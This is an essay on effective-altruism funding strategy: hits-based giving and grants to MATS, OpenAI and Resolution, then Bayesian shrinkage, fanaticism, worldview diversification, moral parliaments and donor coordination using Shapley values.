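Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a funder is following these rules well, because a careless funder also backs unproven ideas that its friends like and can explain each failure as necessary for future successes. Karnofsky admitted that overconfidence was a real risk, and that his organization's write-ups would not always persuade readers who didn't already trust it.

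Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes a somewhat more cautious version. The funder now turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like, and its staff forecast each grant's chances and track the results. It suspects its models are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which it treats as a practical reason to favor lower-risk grants. Berger, its chief executive, once thought the best grants were either very safe or very risky, but he now writes in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that policy and research grants of medium risk can compete with both.

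Approval has become easier, though. In 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna both had to agree to every grant. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

### The record on AI safety

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving says the first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now reports 446 fellows and more than 150 papers. It says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups and about 80% work directly in AI safety or security. Elsewhere, MATS limits the 80% figure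 to people who graduated before 2025.

The alumni figures don't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. MATS admits 4% to 7% of applicants, so it selects people who already had good prospects. If 80 of every 100 alumni work on AI safety and 60 would have done so without the program, it added 20. The 123 respondents to a MATS alumni survey were disproportionately engaged and successful, according to an unsigned analysis that treats their answers as an upper bound on the program's impact. Later grants also paid for much of the growth. The first grant helped to start something large, but its effect on the risk from AI is much harder to determine. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025.

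The grant to OpenAI is far more controversial. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years in a partnership that also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

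Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI wasn't getting a meaningful amount of money, so it must have been getting an endorsement. Later critics added that the endorsement drew safety-minded people into a company that was speeding up AI development. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the board seat helped keep safety on the agenda. In a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky emphasized the value of taking part in OpenAI's early decisions and called it highly debatable whether the company had done more harm than good.

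Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but he returned within days and the directors most closely associated with safety lost their seats. If the dismissal had lasted, many people might now judge the grant differently. Board discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't check what the seat achieved before the dismissal, and they disagree about whether the grant reduced or increased the risk.

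The 2026 grant to Resolution is too recent to judge. It consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient is the only funder so far, and it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is slightly more than Coefficient spent on over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, so it concentrates a year's worth of funding in one organization, though Resolution will pursue several lines of research and pass some of the money on to others.

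Resolution aims either to make progress towards more reliable alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Both would be useful, but almost any result could count as one or the other. Coefficient will learn more from this grant if it has already written down which results, by which date, would count as a failure.

### Who decides what counts as a hit?

On its page about hits-based giving, Coefficient chose to list AI-based protein design, the movement to allow more housing, and corporate campaigns for caged hens as successes. None of these is in AI safety, although Berger's annual letter lists starting that field among the organization's biggest wins. Housing campaigners can point to new laws and animal campaigners to company pledges, but AI safety's successes so far are mostly people trained, organizations founded and research published. Whether these have lowered the risk of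 catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

Coefficient also lists disappointments. Its gene-drive research against malaria hasn't yet saved any lives, and Congress never authorized most of the pandemic funding its grantees campaigned for. Listing these is more candid than listing only successes, but a few examples of each can't show how often its grants succeed.

The historical examples have the same weakness. A historian who studies 100 successful grants can't tell from them whether 9,900 other risky grants failed or 990,000 did. Karnofsky replied that the donors he named would each have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. That helps somewhat, but he chose the issues knowing which had produced a success. His examples also show how large an effect was, not whether it was good. One was the conservative legal movement in the United States,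 which people will call a success or a disaster depending on their politics.

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. A fair version would include every grant from a given year, use forecasts recorded at the time, and have outsiders judge what would have happened without the money. For AI safety, the judges would still have to guess how much the risk had changed.

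### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

A funder can also overestimate a grant's value before making it. Suppose 100 proposed grants are all worth 1x, and the funder's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will then be about 300x. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one will usually be too high, because the funder picked it for being high. Hits-based funders are especially exposed to this error because they look for extreme estimates.

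The standard remedy is *Bayesian shrinkage*, which combines an estimate with a *prior*, a view of how good such grants usually are. The calculation uses logarithms, so that each factor of ten counts equally. Let s be the spread of true values in orders of magnitude and e the typical error of the estimate. If the prior has a median of 1x and both follow bell curves, then

log(adjusted estimate) = log(original estimate) × s² ÷ (s² + e²).

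Suppose s is half an order of magnitude and the original estimate is 1,000x, whose logarithm is 3. With an error of one order of magnitude, the multiplier is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the adjusted logarithm is 0.6, which corresponds to about 4x. With an error of a quarter of an order of magnitude, the multiplier is 0.8 and the result is about 250x.

| Typical error of a 1,000x estimate | Adjusted value if s is 0.5 | Adjusted value if s is 1 |
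|---|---|---|
| A quarter of an order of magnitude | 250x | 670x |
| Half an order of magnitude | 32x | 250x |
| One order of magnitude | 4x | 32x |
| Two orders of magnitude | 1.5x | 4x |

These are medians. The expected values are somewhat higher, at about 7x instead of 4x and 290x instead of 250x.

Shrinkage can reverse a ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. If s is 0.5, an AI grant estimated at 100x with an error of one order of magnitude falls to 2.5x, while a health grant estimated at 10x with an error of a quarter of an order falls only to 6x. An error of one order of magnitude is not a pessimistic assumption for AI, given that the deworming estimate was off by two orders and that Coefficient's and GiveWell's estimates differed about threefold even for Coefficient's own health and policy grants.

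A hits-based funder can reasonably object that a bell curve makes extreme successes too rare, since hits-based giving is premised on very unequal returns. If grants ten times as good are only ten times as rare, an estimate of 1,000,000x with an error of one order of magnitude shrinks to about 5,000x, compared with 16x under the half-order prior. But the funder then needs evidence about how returns are distributed among AI safety grants in particular, and a handful of historical successes in farming and medicine provides very little.

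### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky had warned against taking such estimates literally in 2011, when he was running GiveWell. In a 2014 essay he contrasted two ways of making decisions. *Sequence thinking* combines a chain of assumptions into one model and acts on the result. For AI, the model might multiply the chance of catastrophe by the share of that risk that research could prevent and by the number of future lives, and one very large number can outweigh everything else.

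*Cluster thinking* considers the decision from several angles and limits the influence of any single one. A grantmaker might look at the model, the opinions of people in the field, the team's record, and how similar predictions have turned out. Averaging the results would let one extreme estimate dominate. If one approach values a grant at 1,000,000x and four others at 1x, the average is still about 200,000x. A cluster thinker treats the first result as one consideration in favor and asks how robust it is.

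Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions, but valued sequence thinking for finding new ideas and explaining them. His later advice to look at the best plausible case is consistent with this if the funder uses it to find candidates. Ranking grants by their best cases exposes the funder to the optimizer's curse. A drawback of cluster thinking is that critics can't easily check a judgement that nobody has written down as a calculation. Cluster thinking might also have led a funder to reject AI safety in 2015, when few experts took the subject seriously.

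### Tiny chances of vast value

Some estimates stay enormous even after heavy shrinkage, because the possible payoff has no limit. In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the view that for any certain good, however large, there is some payoff so vast that even a tiny chance of it is worth more. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon promises his victim an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for the victim's wallet today. If the victim gives the promise any fixed, nonzero probability of being true, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

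Rejecting fanaticism turns out to be costly too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a person who is certain to live one more year. A stranger offers ten years instead, with a 99.9% chance of getting them. The next offer again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once. There are only three ways to respond:

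- accept the final gamble, which is fanatical
- refuse some trade along the way, which means turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a very slightly lower chance
- hold that each trade is an improvement but the whole series isn't, which makes preferences inconsistent.

Beckstead and Thomas also show that a limit on value can make today's choices depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well people lived in distant galaxies or long ago. However, Jeffrey Sanford Russell found that a general principle behind this argument is also inconsistent with fanaticism. The theorems therefore show that every consistent rule has some implication most people would dislike, not that donors should be fanatics.

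The popular rule of ignoring any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million, works badly for problems that many people address in small steps. Suppose 1,000 donors can each reduce a risk by one in 2 million. Under this rule, each would ignore the opportunity, though together they could reduce the risk by one in 2,000.

### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

Some donors would rather save 500 lives for certain than fund a grant with a 10% chance of saving 5,000. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this preference by giving more weight to worse outcomes. In one version, a chance p of the better outcome counts as p². The 10% chance then counts as 1%, and the risky grant is worth only 50 lives.

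Caution can favor funding AI safety if donors are cautious about what happens to the world rather than about whether their own grant succeeds. If safety work raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 90.1%, the weighted chance rises from 81% to 81.18%, which makes the work 1.8 times as valuable as it would be under ordinary expected value. Safety research then resembles insurance, which most likely pays nothing but protects against the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is instead a long future full of suffering, the same caution could count against preventing extinction.

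*Ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown odds, can also favor either bed nets or AI safety research, depending on which outcome a donor most wants to avoid. A donor who assumes the worst plausible effect of safety research will prefer bed nets, while one who assumes the highest plausible level of danger from AI, perhaps 50%, will want more safety research.

### Cluelessness

Estimating expected value also requires some idea of whether an action helps or harms in the long run. Delaying a stranger by a minute could change which children are later born and so alter history. Hilary Greaves argues that we can ignore such effects because there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. She worries more about *complex cluelessness*, where there are substantial reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them.

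The OpenAI grant could have done good or harm. A board seat might have made a leading company safer, while money and prestige might have helped it build dangerous systems sooner. Shrinkage reduces the size of an estimate but doesn't show whether the effect is good or bad. The same problem applies to bed nets, since saving lives changes population, economic growth and politics for generations. Donors who don't know how to weigh these effects could reasonably favor work whose benefits don't depend on a contested theory of how AI development will go.

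### How small are the probabilities for AI?

Experts don't generally describe the danger from AI as a tiny probability. The estimates that Shulman and Thornley relied on range from 5% to more than 10%. They could be far too high, but people buy insurance against much less likely events. On 80,000 Hours' estimates, doubling the field's effort would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, and a government could reasonably act on odds like that.

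The chance that one grant makes the difference is much smaller. If that reduction costs $15 billion, $1 million reduces the risk by about 1 in 15 million. That is similar to the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election, which Andrew Gelman and colleagues put at about 1 in 10 million in the closest states in 2008. Few people consider it fanatical to vote because of that chance. The stakes are also finite if the donor counts only people now alive.

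Fanaticism becomes a problem when the case for a grant depends on the size of the distant future. If a donor counts 100 million years of future people, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 80 trillion does as much expected good as $1 million of health grants. No one could tell such a small effect from zero, or rule out that the grant raises the risk by the same amount.

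## Why would a funder split its budget among worldviews?

In 2018, Open Philanthropy described a funder who thinks worldview A is 80% likely to be right and worldview B 20% likely, but whose grants could do 1,000 times as much good if B is right. Giving according to B then has 250 times the expected value of giving according to A (200 versus 0.8). If B counts future people fully and A doesn't, a funder who maximizes expected value would give nearly everything to AI and other extinction risks, despite thinking A is four times as likely to be right. *Worldview diversification* means dividing a budget among several worldviews instead of giving it all to the one with the highest expected value.

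Animals raise the same problem. In *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, Karnofsky estimated that corporate campaigns spared 200 hens from cages per dollar and that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, which works out to 100 hen-years per dollar. Malaria nets cost about $100 per human year. The campaigns therefore did 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen-year counts as much as a human year, and none if hens don't matter. Using Todd's average of about 12 hens per dollar would reduce the multiple from 10,000 to about 600.

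### The choice of unit can reverse the answer

Comparing expected values requires a common unit, and a funder who is unsure about moral values may have no neutral way to choose one. On Karnofsky's figures, $100 buys either one human year or 10,000 hen-years. The funder might think a human year is equally likely to be worth 100 hen-years or 1 million.

- Measured in human years, a hen-year is worth either 0.01 or 0.000001, which averages about 0.005. The hen campaign wins by 50 to 1.
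- Measured in hen-years, a human year is worth about 500,000 on average. The nets win by 50 to 1.

When a funder is unsure about a fact, such as how much pain a hen feels, human years are the natural unit because people know what their own pain is like. No unit is as obvious when the funder is unsure what has value. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* makes this lack of a shared scale, known as *incommensurability*, its main argument for splitting the budget. It acknowledges that the position is controversial and that splitting will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

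### Reasons a maximizer could accept

Even if the good done under each worldview can be measured in a common unit, splitting the budget can do the most good when returns diminish quickly. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, at the scale he was considering, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of which was five times as good as each of the others. An equal split achieves 14 units of good (5 from the best worldview and 1 from each of the other nine), while giving everything to the best one achieves 10 (twice 5).

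But a maximizer can do better than an equal split. The last column of the table shows the share that does the most good, assuming that the good done depends on the money spent in the same way at every budget.

| Advantage of the best worldview | Good from an equal split | Good from giving it everything | Its share in the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 times | 14 | 10 | 53% |
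| 10 times | 19 | 20 | 75% |
| 100 times | 109 | 200 | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 1,009 | 2,000 | over 99.9% |

As Karnofsky acknowledged, diminishing returns therefore justify a wide split only if the worldviews have roughly similar expected value. He thought they did, partly because he was unsure how to model expected value at all. Someone who accepts the ratio of 250 to 1 has almost no reason to split.

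Working in several causes also makes it easier to change course. A funder that decides in ten years that it undervalued animals can expand quickly if it already employs people who know the field. A maximizer should value this flexibility, but keeping it justifies only a small program in each cause rather than a large share of the budget. Karnofsky thought a cause gained a great deal from having one full-time specialist and one to three colleagues who could give informed feedback, and much less from additional staff.

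Variety also helps a funder judge its own methods. If it backs ten very different long shots and all fail, it has some evidence that its methods are bad, whereas a funder that supports only AI safety may never find out. These reasons apply mainly to large organizations. Karnofsky didn't think an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year should diversify, and gifts of that size are unlikely to use up a cause's best opportunities.

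### Fairness and caution

Karnofsky also asked what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would become rich. Suppose ten people each have a favorite cause. If the one who becomes rich spends everything on a single cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the others get none. If that person splits the money equally, every cause gets 1 unit. Beforehand, each person can expect their cause to get 0.2 units without a deal to split the money and 1 unit with one, so all ten would agree to it. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to share the winnings.

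This deal is hypothetical, though, unlike the friends' promise. A funder that already has the money can double what its favorite cause receives by ignoring the deal. To honor it, the funder has to believe that people should keep agreements they would have made, a moral principle separate from maximizing expected value.

Open Philanthropy made another exception out of ordinary moral caution. It planned to reserve about 10% of its capital for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people that doesn't depend on exotic or speculative claims. It would allocate this money by following GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky trusted people's motives more when they made real sacrifices to help the less fortunate. The other board members generally didn't share his reasoning, but they agreed that the allocation mattered, and he thought they would be more nervous about self-deception without it.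 A funder trying to do the most good can take that worry seriously, because a funder that deceives itself will choose bad grants. The 10% figure was a judgement, and Karnofsky considered anything below 1% clearly too small and anything above 50% clearly too large.

### How the money was to be divided

Under the 2018 plan, a worldview's share would depend first on how likely staff thought they were to endorse it after long reflection. Staff would then raise the share of worldviews with more at stake, though by less than expected value implies. In the opening example, B would get more than 20% of the money but not all of it.

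Staff would also try to honor deals that supporters of different worldviews might have made before they knew the facts. For example, the supporters might have agreed to give long-term causes more money if the risk of civilization's permanent collapse turned out to be above one level, and less if it turned out to be below another.

AI did well on most of these tests. Karnofsky was skeptical of the population ethics behind longtermism, but he thought longtermism had the most at stake, that the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risk were unusually good, and that other philanthropists were neglecting them. He thought it reasonably likely that he would recommend over half of all capital for long-term causes. He also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and science. Open Philanthropy had no settled procedure for combining these considerations, so the shares would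 depend on judgement and negotiation, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

### A swap that helps both budgets

*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), an essay by a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, objects that fixed annual budgets imply an exchange rate between causes that changes from year to year. For example, a funder might give $100 million a year each to health and AI safety, even though health has the better projects this year and AI safety will have them next year.

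| | Healthy years from an extra $1 million for health | Cut in extinction risk from an extra $1 million for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Year 2 | 5,000 | 4 in 100 million |

This split implicitly counts extinction as a loss of 1 trillion healthy years in year 1 and 125 billion in year 2. Suppose the manager of the AI budget lends the health budget $10 million in year 1 and gets it back in year 2. The loan adds 100,000 healthy years in year 1 and subtracts 50,000 in year 2. AI safety spending reduces extinction risk by 10 in 100 million less in year 1 and by 40 in 100 million more in year 2. Both managers should want the swap, whatever the right exchange rate between healthy years and extinction risk is.

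But they don't need to trade if each can move money between years. Health could spend $10 million of next year's allocation early while AI safety saved $10 million, with the same results, so the objection is strongest against budgets fixed by the year. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital, which would let each budget hold money back for better opportunities. But it also wanted fairly stable annual spending, because specialists can plan around it and nobody has to compare every grant with the options in every other cause. A funder has to weigh that convenience against the lost gains.

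Some gains require a deal between the managers of different budgets. For example, two managers might share the cost of vaccine research that would save lives now and reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, even if neither would pay for it alone.

The essay questions whether bargaining is the best solution, because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as negotiating skill. It favors having the funder estimate how much it values each outcome, then equalize marginal value across causes and years. It acknowledges that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. A funder can still avoid this kind of waste by applying any exchange rate consistently, even if, as a defender of incommensurability would argue, no research can reveal the right one. Coefficient Giving applies similar reasoning within global health when it tries to equalize its funding bar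 and GiveWell's.

### Moral parliaments

A *moral parliament* is a model in which delegates represent worldviews, usually in proportion to the funder's confidence in each, and decide together how to spend the money. The outcome depends heavily on the decision rule. In the opening example, let s be the share of the budget that goes to B, and suppose each delegate values only their own worldview's grants. If returns don't diminish, expected value is

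0.2 × 1,000s + 0.8 × (1 − s),

which is highest when B gets everything. *Nash bargaining*, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that side's weight:

(1,000s)^0.2 × (1 − s)^0.8.

If both sides get nothing without a deal, this score is highest when B gets 20%. The factor of 1,000 doesn't change which split scores highest, because it raises every split's score by the same proportion.

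Rethink Priorities built a tool for comparing such rules. The organization modeled a parliament on the effective altruism movement, using a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians. The parliament divided money among nine hypothetical projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follow the worldview with the most support | Strongly favors catastrophic-risk projects |
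| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Choose the highest average value, weighted by confidence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Delegates rank the options | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Choose options with broad appeal | A mix, with little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Each worldview has a share but can bargain | Nearly the same as the marketplace |

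These results are weak evidence about how much funding AI safety should get, because Rethink Priorities invented the projects and chose default sizes that produced intuitive rankings. In another test, it gave every worldview equal representation and included an imaginary fund that campaigns for laws against existential threats. The fund did poorly at first, but when its assumed scale was ten times larger, it won under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though not under approval voting. The result of bargaining need not depend on how much larger one worldview's stakes are than another's, but it does depend on the projects' relative value within each worldview.

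Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its 2026 cross-cause fund averages the allocations from six rules, weighted by the organization's confidence in each. Averaging reduces the damage from a single bad rule but makes the weights important. Suppose a rule with a weight of 30% gives everything to AI safety, and the other rules give it 10% on average. AI safety then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the money, with 30 of those 37 percentage points coming from one rule. The split also depends on how the model divides total extinction risk among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody knows that division well, and small changes in it can move a significant part of the budget.

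In the opening example, a maximizer would put its whole budget into worldview B despite thinking B probably wrong. Rethink Priorities' argument that putting everything into one cause would require extreme confidence in one's moral judgements therefore doesn't hold for a maximizer. This argument for humility works only if the funder has already rejected maximizing as a way of handling moral doubt, or thinks the stakes are much closer than 1,000 to 1.

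### A billion dollars for GiveWell

Coefficient Giving now works with four broad worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each one, but says it has no precise formula.

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. It expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year, close to the 2018 figure for straightforward charity. In July 2026 it raised the commitment to $1 billion. If nothing else had changed, GiveWell's share would have risen to about 40%, but Coefficient was expanding other work too, including more than $1 billion for AI safety. It called the GiveWell increase a one-off surge. As reasons for the increase, it cited the growth it expects in future giving and GiveWell's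 ability to absorb a large sum without much extra work for Coefficient's staff.

The decision shows how hard it is to track an implied exchange rate. With the bar for health halved, the last $1 million spent on health has to buy only half as many healthy years as before. If the last AI grant were still as effective, the loss from extinction implied by Coefficient's budget would have halved in seven months. But AI spending has roughly tripled since 2025, so the last AI grant may be less effective too, and outsiders can't tell which way the rate moved.

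Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who wrote the announcement, disagreed about one of the reasons for it. Coefficient Giving reports that Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification alongside Coefficient's riskier policy and research grants. Reid thinks the comparison of funding bars already captures any such benefit. In December, Berger had seen extra value in GiveWell's grants even if they were slightly less cost-effective.

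Both kinds of grant help people alive now, so this disagreement is about evidence and risk, not about whose welfare counts. Coefficient already gives GiveWell's more skeptical estimates equal weight when it converts between their units, so Reid could object that Berger counts the same skepticism twice. Berger could answer that a better average estimate doesn't protect a funder whose risky grants all fail together, though a funder that strictly maximizes expected value wouldn't give any up for that protection. The dispute probably made little difference in July, because by Coefficient's own figures GiveWell's last dollar already looked about a third better than Coefficient's.

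Some people thought the increase was a mistake. One critic argued that over ten years the money would do more good in AI safety, biosecurity, American democracy, reproductive technology or new farming methods, but became much less opposed after learning that Coefficient could also afford to expand in other areas. Whether the critic was right depends on what another $825 million could have achieved in those fields. Coefficient says staff time is the main constraint on its AI grantmaking, so the extra money might have done little for AI safety this year, but a committed longtermist could have saved it for later.

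Another commentator, who helps run a separate global health fund, expected the grant to do an enormous amount of good but worried about how much the field now depends on two closely linked funders. Splitting the budget among worldviews doesn't protect against a collapse in the volatile assets behind Coefficient's plans, because every worldview would have less money at once.

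## How should a donor take other donors, present and future, into account?

Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and thousands of individuals choose among many of the same charities, often after reading the same research. Each donor can ask where the next dollar would do the most good, or how the whole group should divide its money. As with Cotton-Barratt's absolute and marginal priorities, the two answers can seem to favor different causes and still be consistent. Suppose causes A and B both have logarithmic returns, and the group's ideal split is 60% for A and 40% for B. If A already has $7 million and B has $3 million, the next dollar does about 1.6 times as much good in B.

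The two questions have different answers when donors can't see each other's choices. If ten people with $1 million each notice that B is short of money and all give to it, A ends up with $7 million and B with $13 million. The best split of $20 million is $12 million for A and $8 million for B, so five of them should have given to each cause. They would have reached that split by giving one at a time and checking the totals before each gift.

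Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes Todd's suggestion that people give to any charity they think is among the best for the community to fund. This spreads simultaneous gifts more widely, but it works only if enough other donors do the same.

### When a gift frees someone else's money

A gift can also change what other donors do. Let s be the share of each dollar that replaces money another funder would have given, and v the value of that funder's next choice compared with the original project. The dollar then does

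1 − s(1 − v)

times as much good as it seems to. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on bed nets. Without it, the British government's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the nets, but it now spends that sum on something half as valuable. Both s and v are 0.5, so the charity's $1 million does as much good as $750,000 spent on nets.

Displacing another funder's grant does no harm if that funder's next choice is just as good. A donor who shares Coefficient's priorities therefore has little reason to avoid charities that Coefficient might fund. A donor who cares only about AI risk has more reason, because Coefficient might spend the freed money on farm animals.

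Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations made this a practical question in 2026. Some people in global health suggested that other donors support smaller charities that year, since there is a limit to how much GiveWell can grant. A GiveWell employee replied that many people had put that limit at $500 million to $600 million before the commitment, and that GiveWell roughly doubled its plans once it expected more money. Coefficient advised donors not to let the news push them towards or away from GiveWell, because it tries to keep its funding bar equal to GiveWell's.

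### Two donors waiting for each other

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. Each would rather keep quiet, let the other pay, and support something else. As an invented example, suppose each has $1 million, the gap is $1 million, and both value filling it at 10 units. Each also has a second choice, which that donor values at 6 units and the other values at 4.

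| What they do | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap, Bob funds his second choice | 14 | 16 |
| Bob fills the gap, Alice funds her second choice | 16 | 14 |
| Each pays half the gap and gives the rest to a second choice | 15 | 15 |
| Both fund their second choices | 10 | 10 |
| Both try to fill the whole gap | 10 | 10 |

GiveWell's ideal was for donors to be honest and split the funding gap. One reader thought donors who trusted each other could do better by pooling what they knew and agreeing on the next best charity. If Alice and Bob found one that both valued at 6, each would get 16.

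In a real case that year, GiveWell thought the deworming charity SCI could use at most $6.3 million, while a donor who planned to give SCI $1 million thought it could use $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have raised $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing to the total. If the donor had said nothing and given last, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint, $6.8 million. SCI would still have raised more if the donor had stayed silent, so the compromise reduced the incentive for secrecy but did not remove it.

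GiveWell also had Good Ventures announce its grants before the year-end giving season. If Good Ventures had waited and topped up each charity to its target, an individual's gift to one charity would only have moved Good Ventures' money to another.

A large funder can deliberately leave part of a charity's funding gap unfilled so that other donors don't withdraw. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that this treats other donors as adversaries before they have done anything uncooperative. The charity also ends up underfunded if those donors don't cover the rest.

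### Dividing the credit

Suppose a project needs two donors and saves 100 lives. If either donor withdraws, it saves nobody, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 lives. Their impacts add up to 200 lives, twice the number saved. The total can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a counterfactual difference to whether it was invented, and their impacts add up to zero.

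The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, gives each participant a share of the total equal to the average of what they add on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. Whichever of Alice and Bob arrives first adds nothing and the other adds 100 lives, so each gets (0 + 100) ÷ 2 = 50. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares always add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, people who never add anything get nothing, and credit for separate projects can be summed.

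Dividing credit among everyone who contributed corrects an error in cost-effectiveness claims. In one of Sempere's examples, four parties each spend $5,000, and all four are needed to save a life. Each could claim to save a life for $5,000, but saving another one the same way would cost $20,000.

Counterfactual reasoning can mislead donors who are deciding where to give. If two donors could save 100 lives through a joint project that needs them both, or 60 lives each on their own, they should work separately and save 120. The Shapley value favors this choice, since it credits each donor with only 50 lives for the joint project. Under counterfactual reasoning, however, a donor who expects the other to back the joint project will back it too, because all 100 lives then depend on that donor's contribution. Sempere concludes that donors should maximize their Shapley value.

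But if Bob has already paid for the joint project and can't get his money back, Alice has to choose between finishing it, which saves 100 lives, and saving 60 lives another way. She should finish the project, whatever her share of the credit. Defenders of the Shapley value answer that a payment already made is part of the circumstances, so Alice's share is the full 100, the same as her counterfactual impact.

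Splitting credit equally can also mislead donors who are still deciding whether to give. Suppose Alice could save 60 lives alone, Bob could save 10 alone, and together they could save 100. Alice would abandon the joint project if she compared the 60 with her equal share of 50. The Shapley value takes into account what each could do alone and credits Alice with 75 lives and Bob with 25, so she stays. With dozens of funders, hardly anyone could do this calculation. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept the Shapley value in principle but think it requires far more information than aid donors ever have.

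A project's Shapley value also depends on who counts as one participant. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each. A donor choosing between projects does better to predict how other funders will respond, ideally by asking them, and to use Shapley values only for reporting results.

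### Organizations that don't exist yet

Côté and Steuwer also criticize what they call "myopic marginalism", the assumption that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. Two people can move a boulder that neither could move alone, but an employer who saw that the first worker achieved nothing, and expected the same of the second, would never hire anyone. Social change can work the same way. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

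Berger described a related problem with Coefficient Giving's "marginalist" approach in his March 2026 letter. He wrote that many of the funder's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the funding bar. For these grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or help build the organization. Comparing last dollars can't identify such a grant, because there is no proposal to compare until someone has done that work.

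Staff time is the main constraint. Imagine a grantmaker who has time either to renew ten $1 million grants that are 10% better than the funding bar, or to recruit a founder for a $5 million organization that is three times as good as the bar. Whatever she doesn't spend goes to other grants at the bar. The renewals add the equivalent of $1 million in value, while the new organization adds $10 million and uses half as much money. Even with a 50% chance of finding a founder, recruiting is five times as valuable in expectation.

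Berger doesn't want to abandon marginal reasoning. A funder that supports anything above its bar stays open to ideas it didn't think of, while one with a grand strategy can end up treating grantees like subcontractors. He also warned that building new organizations might keep AI giving from growing much in 2026. AI giving has grown a great deal anyway, partly through very large grants such as the one to Resolution.

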